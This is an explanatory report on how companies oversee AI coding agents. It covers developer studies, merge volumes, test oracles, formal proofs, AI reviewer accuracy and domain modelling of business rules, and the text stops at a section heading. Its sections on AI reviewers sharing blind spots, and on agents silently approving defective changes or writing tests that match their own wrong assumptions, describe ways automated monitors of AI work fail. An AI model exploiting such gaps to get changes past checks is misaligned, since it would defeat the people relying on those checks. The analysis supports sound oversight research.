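# Expert oversight of AI coding tools in companies: which software tasks still need a skilled person, and why

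## How AI-written code reaches production, and where people step in

A coding agent is an AI system that plans a software task, edits files, runs commands and tests, and proposes or makes changes to a program. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. In many companies, agents now write much of the code, and other AI systems often review it. People keep some oversight by directing the agent, watching it, checking its output or approving the result. Some of that oversight requires an expert who knows the system, the business or the risk well enough to judge whether a change is right. Agents can produce changes faster than experts can read them, so a company has to choose which changes get an expert's attention.

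### From request to production

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers correct the delivery address after they have paid. An employee writes a task description, which may be one line in a chat window or a full specification of what the software should do. The agent searches the repository, which holds the program's code and its history, and drafts a plan that lists which files to change, in what order, and how to test the result. The employee can correct the plan or approve it unchanged.

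Next, the agent edits a separate copy of the code. It then runs tests, which are small programs that check whether the code does what it should. If any fail, the agent reads the error messages and tries again until all the tests pass. Programmers call the resulting set of added, removed and changed lines a diff.

The shop's main code has not changed yet. The agent or the employee now opens a pull request, which submits the diff for checks and approval. This starts continuous integration (CI), in which a server builds the program with the change and runs automated tests, usually many more than the agent ran. A colleague or an AI reviewer may also read the diff. An AI reviewer is a model used to find faults in a change rather than to write it. The company's merge gate is the set of conditions a change must meet before it can merge into the main code, for instance that every test passes and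 that one engineer other than the author approves.

Many companies release merged code gradually into production, the live system that customers use. They release it to one customer in a hundred and then to more, often behind a feature flag, which turns the new behaviour on or off without a fresh release. Engineers and automatic alarms monitor the change for errors, slow pages or, in this case, a jump in lost parcels. If something goes wrong, the engineers roll back to the previous version, and they may also revert the change, which removes it from the main code. A company's revert rate is the share of merged changes that it later undoes. Rolling back repairs only the software, so it doesn't recover parcels that have already gone to the wrong address.

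A person can step in anywhere along this path, and companies differ a good deal in where they require it. On the team that builds Claude Code, an automatic classifier determines whether a change needs approval from two people, one or none (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*).

### Four forms of oversight

Most writing on the oversight of agents is about what people should do. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025 about what they actually do, and sorted the answers into four forms of work.

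Some developers set rules for the agent before giving it any task. They kept a file of standing instructions in the repository, listed commands the agent could never run (deleting things, for example) and ruled out certain code libraries. One developer called the instruction file "the most important asset". Other developers left every setting at its default, and one used an agent that a different team had configured.

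Once there is a task, the developer and agent draft a plan together, and the developer divides the work into pieces small enough to test separately. Sometimes the developer writes the most important code by hand and lets the agent fill in the rest. The developers had learned to work this way after agents left alone with large tasks made an important technical decision in one part of a project and a conflicting one hours later. Their main difficulty was knowing how much to spell out, since an agent may need to be told requirements that seem obvious to a person, such as that the code must be secure or easy to maintain.

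Live monitoring means following the agent's log and written reasoning while it works, and stopping it when it strays. The developers rarely did this. When they did interrupt the agent, their corrections often failed, and one developer found it better to stop, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Later review, the form developers talked about most, covers all checks made after the agent has finished, such as reading the diff, running tests, or asking another model for an opinion. Developers reviewed more closely when the stakes were higher. One working on part of a larger system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another, building throwaway demonstrations, was content to let the agent "run wild". Review was also tiring, because people have only a superficial understanding of code they did not write, and because each correction by the agent could affect other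 parts of the code, so developers had to reread the whole change.

Under that load the developers took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries instead of reading the code. They also tended to trust the agent where they knew least, which is the opposite of what a company would want from an expert check. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before.

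The sample limits how widely these findings apply. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The fourfold division also partly reflects the researchers' questions about what people did before, during and after the agent's run, so it leaves out most of what happens after the merge. The developers delegated fairly small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is why the developers seldom watched the agent live, so that finding may not hold for agents that work alone for hours.

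### What developers hand over and what they keep

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) also highlights joint planning and later review. Between August and October 2025, the researchers observed 13 developers and surveyed 99 more, all with at least three years of professional experience. "Vibe coding" means accepting an AI's code without reading it carefully, and none of the 13 observed developers fully vibe coded. Nine were working in areas they knew, and they reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, working outside their field, let the agent lead and did not always read its code, but they watched what the program did and refused additions they did not want. The last wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the system. Two developers had plans of more than 70 steps, and neither let the agent carry out more than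 six at a time.

The survey answers show roughly which tasks these developers would delegate. The table gives the number of responses in which developers called an agent suitable or unsuitable for each kind of work.

| Kind of work | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Tedious or repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
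| High-level planning and design | 13 | 23 |
| Fitting code into existing or old systems | 3 | 17 |
| Business logic and domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive work | 0 | 8 |

Huang and colleagues recruited their survey respondents from people active around AI projects on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. The respondents were not looking for reasons to dislike agents, so their reservations carry some weight. But the counts are small, come from free-text answers, and concern the agents of 2025. The researchers expected the list of suitable tasks to change as the tools improved. It probably has, since Anthropic alone released eleven models between February and September 2026, according to a chart by the programmer Simon Willison in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026).

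*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger study, analysed 1,535 written answers from 448 Microsoft developers about what they did and did not want AI to handle. It placed each answer on a five-step scale of autonomy: AI has no role; it only makes suggestions; it does the work, but nothing takes effect until the developer signs off; it decides and acts, with an optional veto for the developer; or it acts with minimal human involvement. The typical answer fell on the middle step, where AI does the work and the developer signs off. In 74% of answers, developers kept at least that much control. In 10% they wanted only a veto, and in 16% they accepted minimal human involvement.

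The developers were more willing to delegate checking than designing, though many still wanted to make the final decision on a review. The odds of accepting more autonomy were 1.67 times as high for testing, review and security work as for writing code, 0.42 times as high for design and planning, and 0.33 times as high for a group that included mentoring, communication and learning. For design, the typical developer wanted only suggestions.

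These preferences for control do not show that the work needs a person. Some developers kept tasks for themselves because they enjoyed them. Developers were willing to give AI less autonomy on tasks they identified with more strongly, but how important they thought a task was made no measurable difference. Responsibility had a narrower effect. Developers who felt answerable for a task were less willing to let AI go beyond advising and produce the work itself. One explained that approving a change "puts my name on it". Developers with more experience of AI were willing to give it more autonomy. If that pattern holds over time, the 26% will grow as developers get used to the tools, but a survey taken at one point in time cannot establish that.

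### How much code there is to oversee

Reading every line was a practical rule when developers gave an agent one or two steps at a time. The volume of code has since made it harder to follow, most visibly at the companies that make the agents. Wang reports that Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, adds that an agent that takes requests through the chat program Slack lands 65% of that team's product engineering pull requests. In Anthropic's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, the number of changes merged per day rose from about 1,000 on a weekday in January 2026 to about 2,500 in May and more than 30,000 in September, according to Anthropic (2026).

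Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, is a more typical company than Anthropic, though still a technology firm. *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes how its engineers used AI to go from about 30 pull requests a day to about 70. The number of changes affects whether people can read them all. If a person spent ten minutes on each change (an assumption, and for many changes a generous one), Honeycomb would need about 12 hours of reading a day, which would be expensive but could be shared among a team of engineers. Anthropic would need 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people doing nothing else, which is impractical.

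Agents started more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to the site's annual statistics (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). That figure includes proposed changes that were never merged, and it mixes companies with hobby projects. Large banks disagree on who should direct an agent. *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs largely restricts AI coding tools to engineers and quantitative specialists, while BNY opens them to staff at large.

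### Why involve a person at all

A company may want a person in the process to catch faults, to decide what the software should do, or to answer for the result. One approval on a pull request often serves all three purposes, which makes them easy to confuse, but they are separate in the shop's address feature.

The agent might forget to recalculate the delivery charge when a parcel's destination moves abroad. It doesn't matter whether a person or a tool finds that fault, as long as it is found before customers are affected. But somebody at the shop has to decide whether a customer may change the address until the parcel is packed or until it leaves the warehouse, because the choice trades convenience against cost and fraud. Tests can check the rule only after somebody has chosen it. And if a thief with a stolen password redirects an expensive order, the customer and perhaps a regulator will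 want to know who allowed the feature to go live. Someone will have to answer them, even if tools get better at finding faults.

One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that nobody would need to look at the code if people reviewed the test cases, took full responsibility for them, and made sure that the specification captured what the product's designers wanted. AI could then regenerate the code whenever requirements changed. People would no longer look for faults in the code, but they would still make decisions and be accountable.

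Supporters of keeping human review argue that when an AI has written both the code and its tests, the tests are weak evidence because a person must still check that they capture what was intended. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Position* and say the bottleneck has moved from solving tasks to conveying intent, steering the agent and verifying its work. In *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems*, a review of 23 studies, Alenezi (2026) finds that the literature treats accountability as the part of the job that must stay human. Reviewers also learn how the system works, which a company needs people to know when it plans changes or repairs failures. Those who would mostly end human review point to the effort of reading code and doubt what it achieves. Wang calls the question of whether a human read the code an "imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong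 and which check would best catch it. The Claude Code team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, provided that reverts and incidents do not rise. Between June and September 2026, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%.

That result is hard to dismiss, though it comes from the maker of the tool, and reverts reflect only the faults that somebody noticed. The team also always requires a person's approval for some parts of its code. The two camps disagree about whether a person who reads a diff after all the automated checks have run still finds enough faults to justify the time. Neither camp proposes that agents should choose what a business wants, or that nobody should be accountable when software does harm.

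## What tests, proofs and AI reviewers can settle without a person

Whether a person still needs to read a change after the automated checks have run depends on what those checks can establish. They can establish a lot with little effort, but every check compares the code with some statement of what is right, and it can be no more reliable than that statement.

### The test oracle problem

A test oracle is a way of telling whether a program's output is correct. Suppose a test for the shop's address feature changes a parcel's delivery address from Leeds to Lyon and checks that the delivery charge rises from £4 to £15. The £15 is the oracle. Running the program shows only what it currently charges, so the correct figure has to come from somewhere else, such as the shop's price list, an older version of the software, or an employee who knows the courier's contract. Programmers call the difficulty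 of finding the correct output for a given input the test oracle problem. It is common in business software, where often nobody has written down the correct output.

The problem gets worse when one agent writes both the code and the tests. If the agent wrongly assumes that customers keep their original delivery charge, it will write code that leaves the charge at £4 and a test that expects £4. The test will pass, and so will any others based on the same assumption. An agent can also copy mistakes from existing code into its tests. Ferris and Bonilla (2026) note in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* that incorrect code in a model's prompt can make the tests it writes much less accurate and less likely to find bugs.

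### What each kind of test establishes

A unit test checks one small piece of the program on its own, such as the function that calculates a delivery charge from a country and a weight. It runs quickly, and a pass shows that the piece gives the expected answers for the inputs somebody chose. A pass doesn't show that the expected answers were right or that the pieces work together. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, warns that an agent can pass the unit tests and still break the feature when neither the code nor the test reflects the whole task.

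An end-to-end test uses the whole program as a customer would, for example by logging in, opening an order, changing the address and reaching the confirmation page. Osmani would choose this kind of test if a team could have only one, because a broken feature is unlikely to pass by accident and a failure can come with a screenshot and the step that went wrong. However, these tests are slower and more likely to fail for reasons unrelated to the change. They also check only the steps somebody scripted, so a test that ends at the confirmation page could pass while the warehouse keeps printing the old address.

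In a property test, the programmer writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a software library generates thousands of inputs to test it. For example, an account balance should never fall below zero, and encoding a file and then decoding it should return the original. In the shop, changing an address and changing it back should leave the charge the same. Nobody has to supply the right charge for each address, which avoids part of the oracle problem, and the inputs don't come from the agent that wrote the code. But a program can follow the rule and still be wrong. If the shop charged nothing for any delivery, it would pass this test because the charge would be zero before and after the address changes.

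A differential test feeds the same inputs to an old system and its replacement and reports any difference, treating the old system's output as correct. Osmani recommends this for large migrations, using random inputs or a sample of real customer traffic. Engineers have to filter out trivial differences, such as spacing, and keep a list of places where the new system should behave differently. A pass shows that the two systems agree on those inputs, so an unnoticed fault in the old system can carry over into the new one.

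Test oracles, the sources of expected results that code is checked against, are easier to find for some kinds of work than for others. A team translating a working system into another programming language can run the original to get the expected output for almost every input, while a team adding a feature has only people's descriptions of what they want.

### What a formal proof adds

Tests try some inputs, whereas a formal proof covers all of them. A person or an agent writes the specification in a logical language and then constructs a mathematical argument that the code meets it. A program called a proof checker verifies each step. If the checker accepts the proof, no person needs to read it to settle the narrow question of whether the code meets the specification, even if an agent wrote the proof and it is thousands of lines long.

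A program can provably meet its specification without doing what people wanted, because specifications are easy to get wrong. If the specification for a sorting function requires only that each item in the output be no smaller than the one before it, a function that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the items that went in. Even then, a proof of what is called partial correctness shows only that any answer the program gives is right. A program that runs forever meets that standard, so a full proof must also show that the program finishes.

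Any programmer can spot the gaps in a specification for sorting, but gaps are harder to see in business rules. A proof could show that, for every possible order, the shop's software lets customers change the address until the parcel leaves the warehouse. The proof would be valid even if the shop had meant to allow changes only until the parcel is packed. It would also depend on a description of everything around the code, including the database and the courier's price service. If that service starts quoting in euros instead of the pounds given in the specification, customers pay the wrong amount even though the proof still holds.

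Proof therefore lets an expert read the specification instead of the code. The specification is often shorter, and a person may be able to judge it without following the code. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, offer a precedent. Ferris and Bonilla recall that as checking every generated instruction became less practical, engineers came to rely on correctness proofs, standard test suites and differential testing. They also note that the comparison is limited, because a compiler receives an exact program, while a coding agent has to fill in an incomplete request and may change its own tests.

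### Code that passes the tests but would not be merged

Even good tests from an outside source leave things out. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real issues from 12 popular Python projects. An agent tries to fix each issue, and an automated grader then runs tests written by the people who wrote the original fix, not by the agent. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) examined how well that grader predicts what maintainers, the people who control what joins a project's code, would accept. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four active maintainers from three of the projects review 296 pull requests by five AI models, all but 31 of which had passed the grader. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each pull request.

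The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests that passed the grader, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their judgements. On average, a model's score was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' decisions than by the grader's. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR based the adjustment on the maintainers' reviews of 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, which suggests that their decisions are not perfectly reliable either, so METR treated 68% as full marks.

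The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change: it did not fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The first two are faults that the tests missed. Quality objections are different because a company can write down many of its conventions for the agent or enforce them with a tool. These objections became a larger part of the problem between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus. The pass rate hardly moved, but many changes went from failing the grader to failing only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then mostly improved the quality.

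METR does not present the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work after comments, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without CI. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) found the same pattern on 18 harder tasks from two large repositories. Agents often wrote working code that nobody could use without changes, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. In that study, METR's own staff reviewed the code.

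The newest model in either study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and METR's *Notes* listed no later merge study as of 22 November 2026. The larger study is not much help in predicting how newer models would do. The gap appeared to widen over time, but the trend was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at release.

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, describes a benchmark in which more than 20 open-source maintainers define what "mergeable" means in their own projects. A submission that fails any essential criterion scores zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Even the most capable models struggled with the benchmark when Cognition launched it in June 2026. The benchmark also shows that a maintainer's judgement can be turned into an automated check, though Cognition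 says this takes 40 hours per task.

Evidence from private work is limited but supports the same conclusion. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports that the best of eight configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, resolved 38.8% of attempts at ten tasks from companies' private code. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer and older models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Ten tasks is a very small sample, and a research group's work is only indirect evidence about merging code, but it would still be rash to assume that the newest models have closed the gap.

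### How AI reviewers work, and how often they are right

An AI reviewer can look for some problems that tests don't cover, because it reads the code itself and doesn't need an expected output for each input. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a reviewer the company released in March 2026. Several agents search the change for bugs in parallel. The system then tries to verify each suspected bug to filter out false alarms, ranks the rest by severity, and posts them on the pull request. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. In one case, it flagged a one-line change that would have broken logins to a live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they would have missed the problem.

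In the more recent process that Wang describes, verifying agents vote on each finding, a separate pass looks for security flaws, and any unresolved finding blocks the merge. A second agent also reviews the diff before the pull request is created. It hasn't seen the conversation in which the first agent wrote the code, so it is less likely to interpret the task the same way.

AI reviewers can keep reviewing a change for too long. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and prompts the author to rethink, according to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), by a developer who blogs as paddo. The team also turns every past incident into a test case for the reviewer, and drops any change to the reviewer that doesn't raise its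 score. Those incidents are a good standard for judging the reviewer because they record what really went wrong.

Published figures on the accuracy of AI reviewers seem to conflict. After Anthropic began using its AI reviewer on nearly all pull requests, the share with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer, in 239 open-source repositories. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments, accepted 36.4% and discussed the rest with colleagues.

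Much of the gap comes from differences in what was counted. Anthropic counted findings that engineers marked as incorrect, so its figure leaves out wrong findings that engineers ignored or never read. Lin and colleagues began with 332,693 CodeRabbit comments and kept only the 9% that a developer had replied to. The other 91% include comments that developers followed or ignored without replying, in unknown proportions.

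"Rejected" also covered valid comments suggesting changes the developer didn't want, which made up 42% of rejections. One developer, for example, had left out error handling on purpose because the code was a prototype. The other 58% of rejected comments were invalid, mostly false alarms, so invalid comments made up about 33% of those with replies. The 56.3% rejection rate may also be a little high, because a language model did most of the labelling and was instructed to count a reply as a rejection unless it accepted the suggestion or called in another person.

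The rejection rate depends heavily on the denominator. Developers rejected 10,155 CodeRabbit comments as invalid. By a rough calculation, that is about 3% of all 332,693 comments, the same kind of denominator Anthropic uses for its findings. The remaining difference from Anthropic's figure could easily come from the tools, the users or the dates, since the CodeRabbit data end in September 2025. The share of CodeRabbit comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month. Over the same period, a growing share of the rejections concerned deliberate design choices. A better model does not help much with those without information about what the developer intended.

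Neither figure shows how many faults the reviewers missed. To measure that, researchers need code whose faults they already know. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve current models judged matched pairs of correct and faulty modules in Verilog, a language for designing chips. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but they rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. If 50 of every 1,000 changes contained a fault, the most lenient of those models would raise 19 false alarms and the strictest about 560, which is why designers of AI reviewers put so much effort into verifying findings. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that more elaborate prompts can make a model more likely to criticise correct code.

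Finding everything wrong with a change to a whole repository is harder than giving a verdict on one module. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) had AI reviewers examine 339 agent-written changes. Given the diff and the repository, the reviewers recovered only 23% of 882 reference comments about problems in the code. A model had written these comments by comparing each change with a known good solution. On ordinary pull requests, the same method reproduced 81% of human reviewers' comments, so the reference comments are probably a fair guide to what a reviewer might raise, though some will concern minor points.

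### Shared blind spots

If one AI reviewer misses too many faults, a company can add more reviewers, but how much that helps depends on whether they miss the same faults. If three reviewers each miss 30% of faults and their misses are independent, 2.7% of faults (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) will get past all three.

Now suppose that all three reviewers share a blind spot that contains 200 of those 1,000 faults. Each reviewer still misses 300 faults in total, so it misses 100 of the other 800, or 12.5%. About 0.2% of those 800 (0.125 × 0.125 × 0.125) get past all three, which is one or two faults. With the 200 from the blind spot, about 202 of the 1,000 survive, or 20%.

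| Reviewers | Faults missed by all, if misses are independent | Faults missed by all, with a 20% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% |

A company that tested each reviewer separately would measure a 30% miss rate in both cases. To tell the cases apart, it would have to compare which faults each reviewer missed.

The 20% is an assumption, and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure for code review. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, especially between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, which suggests that the problem may not fade as models improve. Its evidence comes largely from multiple-choice questions. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a code-generation study in which agents accepted an earlier agent's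 mistakes because they shared its training. The paper acknowledges that none of the studies it reviews directly tested an AI author and an AI reviewer working without any outside reference.

AI reviewers miss some problems by chance, and repeating the review helps catch those. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that two reviews by the same model shared only 52.2% of their combined findings, so the second one added some. Other misses recur every time. When paddo replayed real changes from a working codebase, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four of its runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On one other change, every model failed.

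paddo's logs give a small picture of what a second model can add. Over five weeks in September and October 2026, a model from another company reviewed a change 51 times after Claude had already reviewed it. In 45 of those reviews it found at least one bug that held up when Claude checked it, and in 29 it found a serious one, such as a refund that the program counted twice after a payment timed out. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong.

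paddo calls this "a signal, not a benchmark", with good reason. The Claude reviews ran at medium effort, some code changed between the two reviews, and one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 serious results. There was also no comparison with a second review by Claude, which would presumably have found some of the same bugs. Even so, a second model costs little to add, and the logs are a reasonable argument for trying one.

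Changing the model can only remove blind spots that come from the model. Suppose the courier's contract forbids address changes after collection and the contract is not in the repository. Every AI reviewer, whichever company made it, will miss the conflict, and a human reviewer who has never seen the contract will miss it too. A reviewer who knows about the restriction would help, as would a specification that includes it.

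### When the checks themselves fail

Most companies that rely on automated checks also employ engineers who can inspect the code themselves. Ferris and Bonilla studied a case without such engineers. A person with no formal training in software engineering used coding agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice that handled scheduling and payroll and helped with note-taking. She could not have reviewed the code herself. One agent wrote it, and another reviewed it in a fresh context. She then tried each change on a private copy of the system and decided whether to release it. The agents had no access to production data.

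This worked well for anything she could see, such as whether a page behaved as intended. It worked less well for things she could check only through other software. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report left checks that hadn't returned a result out of its pass rate. In the most damaging incident, a monitor wrongly classified a legitimate long-running job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

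These are oracle problems in the monitors themselves. Each monitor ran as coded but measured something other than what the operator cared about. She learned to test the tests by deliberately recreating a fault and confirming that the right check failed. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. Her checks covered 69 of 84 items drawn from three public lists of security weaknesses and the US rules on health data, although she had not consulted those sources when building them.

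This is a single case, and Ferris and Bonilla do not claim that the platform was secure or had fewer defects than it would have had otherwise. The reviewing agents came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same kinds of errors. The case still suggests that someone without programming expertise can direct a good deal of software work if they can observe the result. But for backups and audits, the operator needed to know what each check had measured, which is much harder without technical knowledge.

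### Can agents replace human review?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the strongest published argument that companies should stop requiring people to review code. Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, claims that agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply than people can: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of changes. Monperrus argues that the usual compromise, in which agents write the code and people must approve it, fails because people cannot keep up with the volume. They approve whatever looks plausible and passes its tests, so the company gets a long queue without much assurance. Review already takes 10 to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations. Monperrus would have independent agents approve routine changes and call on people when an agent is unsure or the risk is high.

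The Claude Code team's falling revert rate supports Monperrus's argument, since the team uses a similar system. But the argument's evidence about what agents can do is weak. It relies heavily on SWE-bench, where the best systems went from fixing under 2% of issues to more than 70% in about two years. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can repair code when somebody else has already written the tests, not whether it can judge a change that has no such tests. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

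Monperrus recognises that an agent may miss a defect and silently approve a change, and proposes requiring several agents to review the change and all agree. This works well when agents miss defects by chance, but the calculation above shows that it achieves very little when they share a blind spot. Monperrus notes that a model may overlook the same security flaws it tends to write, and suggests specialised security reviewers. Mistakes that come from missing information are harder to deal with, because the agent has no particular reason to report uncertainty and call for a person.

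*Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 agent-written and 5,044 human-written pull requests that open-source projects had merged over the same period. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes, though agents and people may have taken on different kinds of task. Of the fixes to agents' changes, 69.6% came from the agent that had written the original change. The study cannot show whether closer human review would have caught the faults, because all of these changes had already passed whatever review the projects had.

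Monperrus is probably right that requiring a person to read every diff is a poor use of time for routine changes with a good outside oracle. Monperrus would still keep people for high-risk changes, new architecture, code that a named person must legally answer for, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The last exception is broader than it looks, because such changes are hard to identify. Nothing in the shop's diff shows that the courier's contract limits when an address can change, so neither an agent nor an automatic rule can reliably flag the change for a person. A company can narrow the exception by writing down more of its requirements, but it needs someone who knows the business to do that.

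## Domain modelling: turning business rules into code

Before anyone can check code against a company's rules, somebody has to find out what the rules are and state them precisely enough to program. Programmers call this work domain modelling. The software designer Eric Evans set out one widely used method in his 2004 book *Domain-Driven Design*. He argues that the greatest complexity in many applications lies in the business itself, not in the technology. One project in the book, a web-based trading system, had no domain model. The developers quickly delivered a simple first version, but a year later they could not deliver a second because they could not handle the business rules.

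### How a business rule becomes code

Suppose an online shop offers €20 off to customers who spend at least €100. A customer buys three items at €40 each, pays €100 instead of €120, and sends one item back. The developer who programs the refund needs to know how much the shop should pay back, but the offer doesn't specify the amount.

The developer starts by talking to people who know the business, such as the staff who handle returns and the manager who devised the offer. In one common exercise, event storming, they list events in order (the customer pays, the warehouse receives a returned item, the shop issues a refund) and note who triggers each one and which rules apply. Documents alone are rarely enough. Evans (2015) points out in *Domain-Driven Design Reference* that people talk about their work differently from how they write about it, so some of the clearest descriptions come up in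 conversation and never reach the code or any document.

Next, the group agrees on names. Evans calls this shared vocabulary a ubiquitous language, and the whole team uses it in speech, documents and code. In the shop, "spend" is ambiguous. It could mean the value of what the customer orders or the value of what the customer keeps, and a return might cancel the discount only under the second meaning. Evans wants business experts to object to terms that don't fit their work and developers to watch for ambiguous ones.

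The same word can also mean different things in different parts of a company. A return is a parcel to inspect and put back on a shelf for the warehouse, but money the shop owes for the finance team. Domain-driven design therefore divides the business into bounded contexts, within which each term has one meaning. According to *Domain-Driven Design in Practice* (2026), a context can correspond to a team or a part of the system. Drawing the boundary also helps to establish which context the refund rule belongs to. If finance handles the calculation, the warehouse software only has to report that the item has arrived.

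The developer then decides which rules must always hold, which programmers call invariants. The glossary in O'Reilly's online copy of *Domain-Driven Design* defines an aggregate as a group of objects that the program treats as one unit when data changes, with consistency rules that apply inside it. The shop could treat each order, with its items and refunds, as an aggregate and require that total refunds never exceed what the customer paid.

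The exceptions come last, and developers often find them by trying awkward examples. The shop may want a customer to keep the discount if an item arrived broken. If the three items had cost €80, €30 and €10, the shop could share out the discount by taking €6.67 off each item or a sixth off each price. The refund for the €10 item would be €3.33 the first way and €8.33 the second. Teams seldom think of every such case in advance. The programmer Martin Fowler writes in the foreword to Evans's book that even experienced modellers get their best ideas after the first releases.

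### Three possible refunds

If the shop splits the discount equally among the three items, the customer paid €33.33 for each and gets that amount back. If the shop refunds the list price, the customer gets €40 and keeps the whole discount on the other two items. If the shop withdraws the discount because the customer has kept only €80 worth of goods, it keeps €80 of the €100 payment and refunds €20.

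The rules also behave differently if the customer later sends back the other two items, one at a time.

| Rule | First refund | Second refund | Third refund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the discount | €33.33 | €33.33 | €33.34 | €100 |
| Refund the list price | €40 | €40 | €40 | €120 |
| Withdraw the discount | €20 | €40 | €40 | €100 |

Each rule is defensible. Sharing the discount treats every item alike, and refunding the list price is generous and easy to explain. Withdrawing the discount discourages customers from ordering an extra item to reach €100 and then returning it. The list-price rule violates the invariant unless the shop caps the third refund at €20, because the shop would otherwise pay back €120 on a €100 order. With that cap, all three rules satisfy the invariant, so it can't be used to choose between them.

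Suppose the developer asks a coding agent to let customers return single items and mentions none of this. The agent may use the list price, write code that refunds €40 and write a test that expects €40. The test would pass, but it would also pass if the agent had used €33.33 or €20 in both the code and the test, which is the test oracle problem again. Any of the three versions could pass the other automated checks too, because they can't supply a rule that no document contains.

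Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, describe this as a general problem with coding agents. An agent picks one plausible reading of a request without saying so, and writes code that is correct under that reading but not what the user meant. Later work then builds on the assumption, which makes it harder to correct. The mistake may also be hard to notice in production, because every refund is a believable amount. If the shop handled 10,000 such returns a year, refunding €40 instead of €33.33 would cost it about €67,000.

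### Written down, in somebody's head, or undecided

The agent might lack the right amount for three different reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

The rule may be written down somewhere the agent didn't look, such as the shop's terms of sale or an old email from the finance team. The company can solve this by giving the agent access to these documents and having it search them before it writes any code.

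A business rule may exist only in people's heads. For example, an employee may have worked out refunds by hand for years, always splitting the discount, without ever writing that down. No search will find the rule, so somebody has to interview the employee. An agent could do that if it knew whom to ask and what to ask them.

Finally, the shop may never have decided how to handle returns under the offer, perhaps because the manager who devised it didn't think about them. Then there is no existing rule to find, and the shop needs someone with the authority to choose one and accept what it costs. The same is true if the staff don't follow the terms of sale.

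When an agent searches the repository for a business rule and finds nothing, it can't easily tell whether the rule exists but was never written down, or whether nobody has decided it yet. Asking an employee doesn't always settle this, because they may offer a sensible guess that the agent then records as company policy. *Asking What Matters* (2026) separately studies whether users can answer an agent's questions and whether the missing information affects the task. It would also help if agents asked who had decided a business rule.

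### Building a model from a written description

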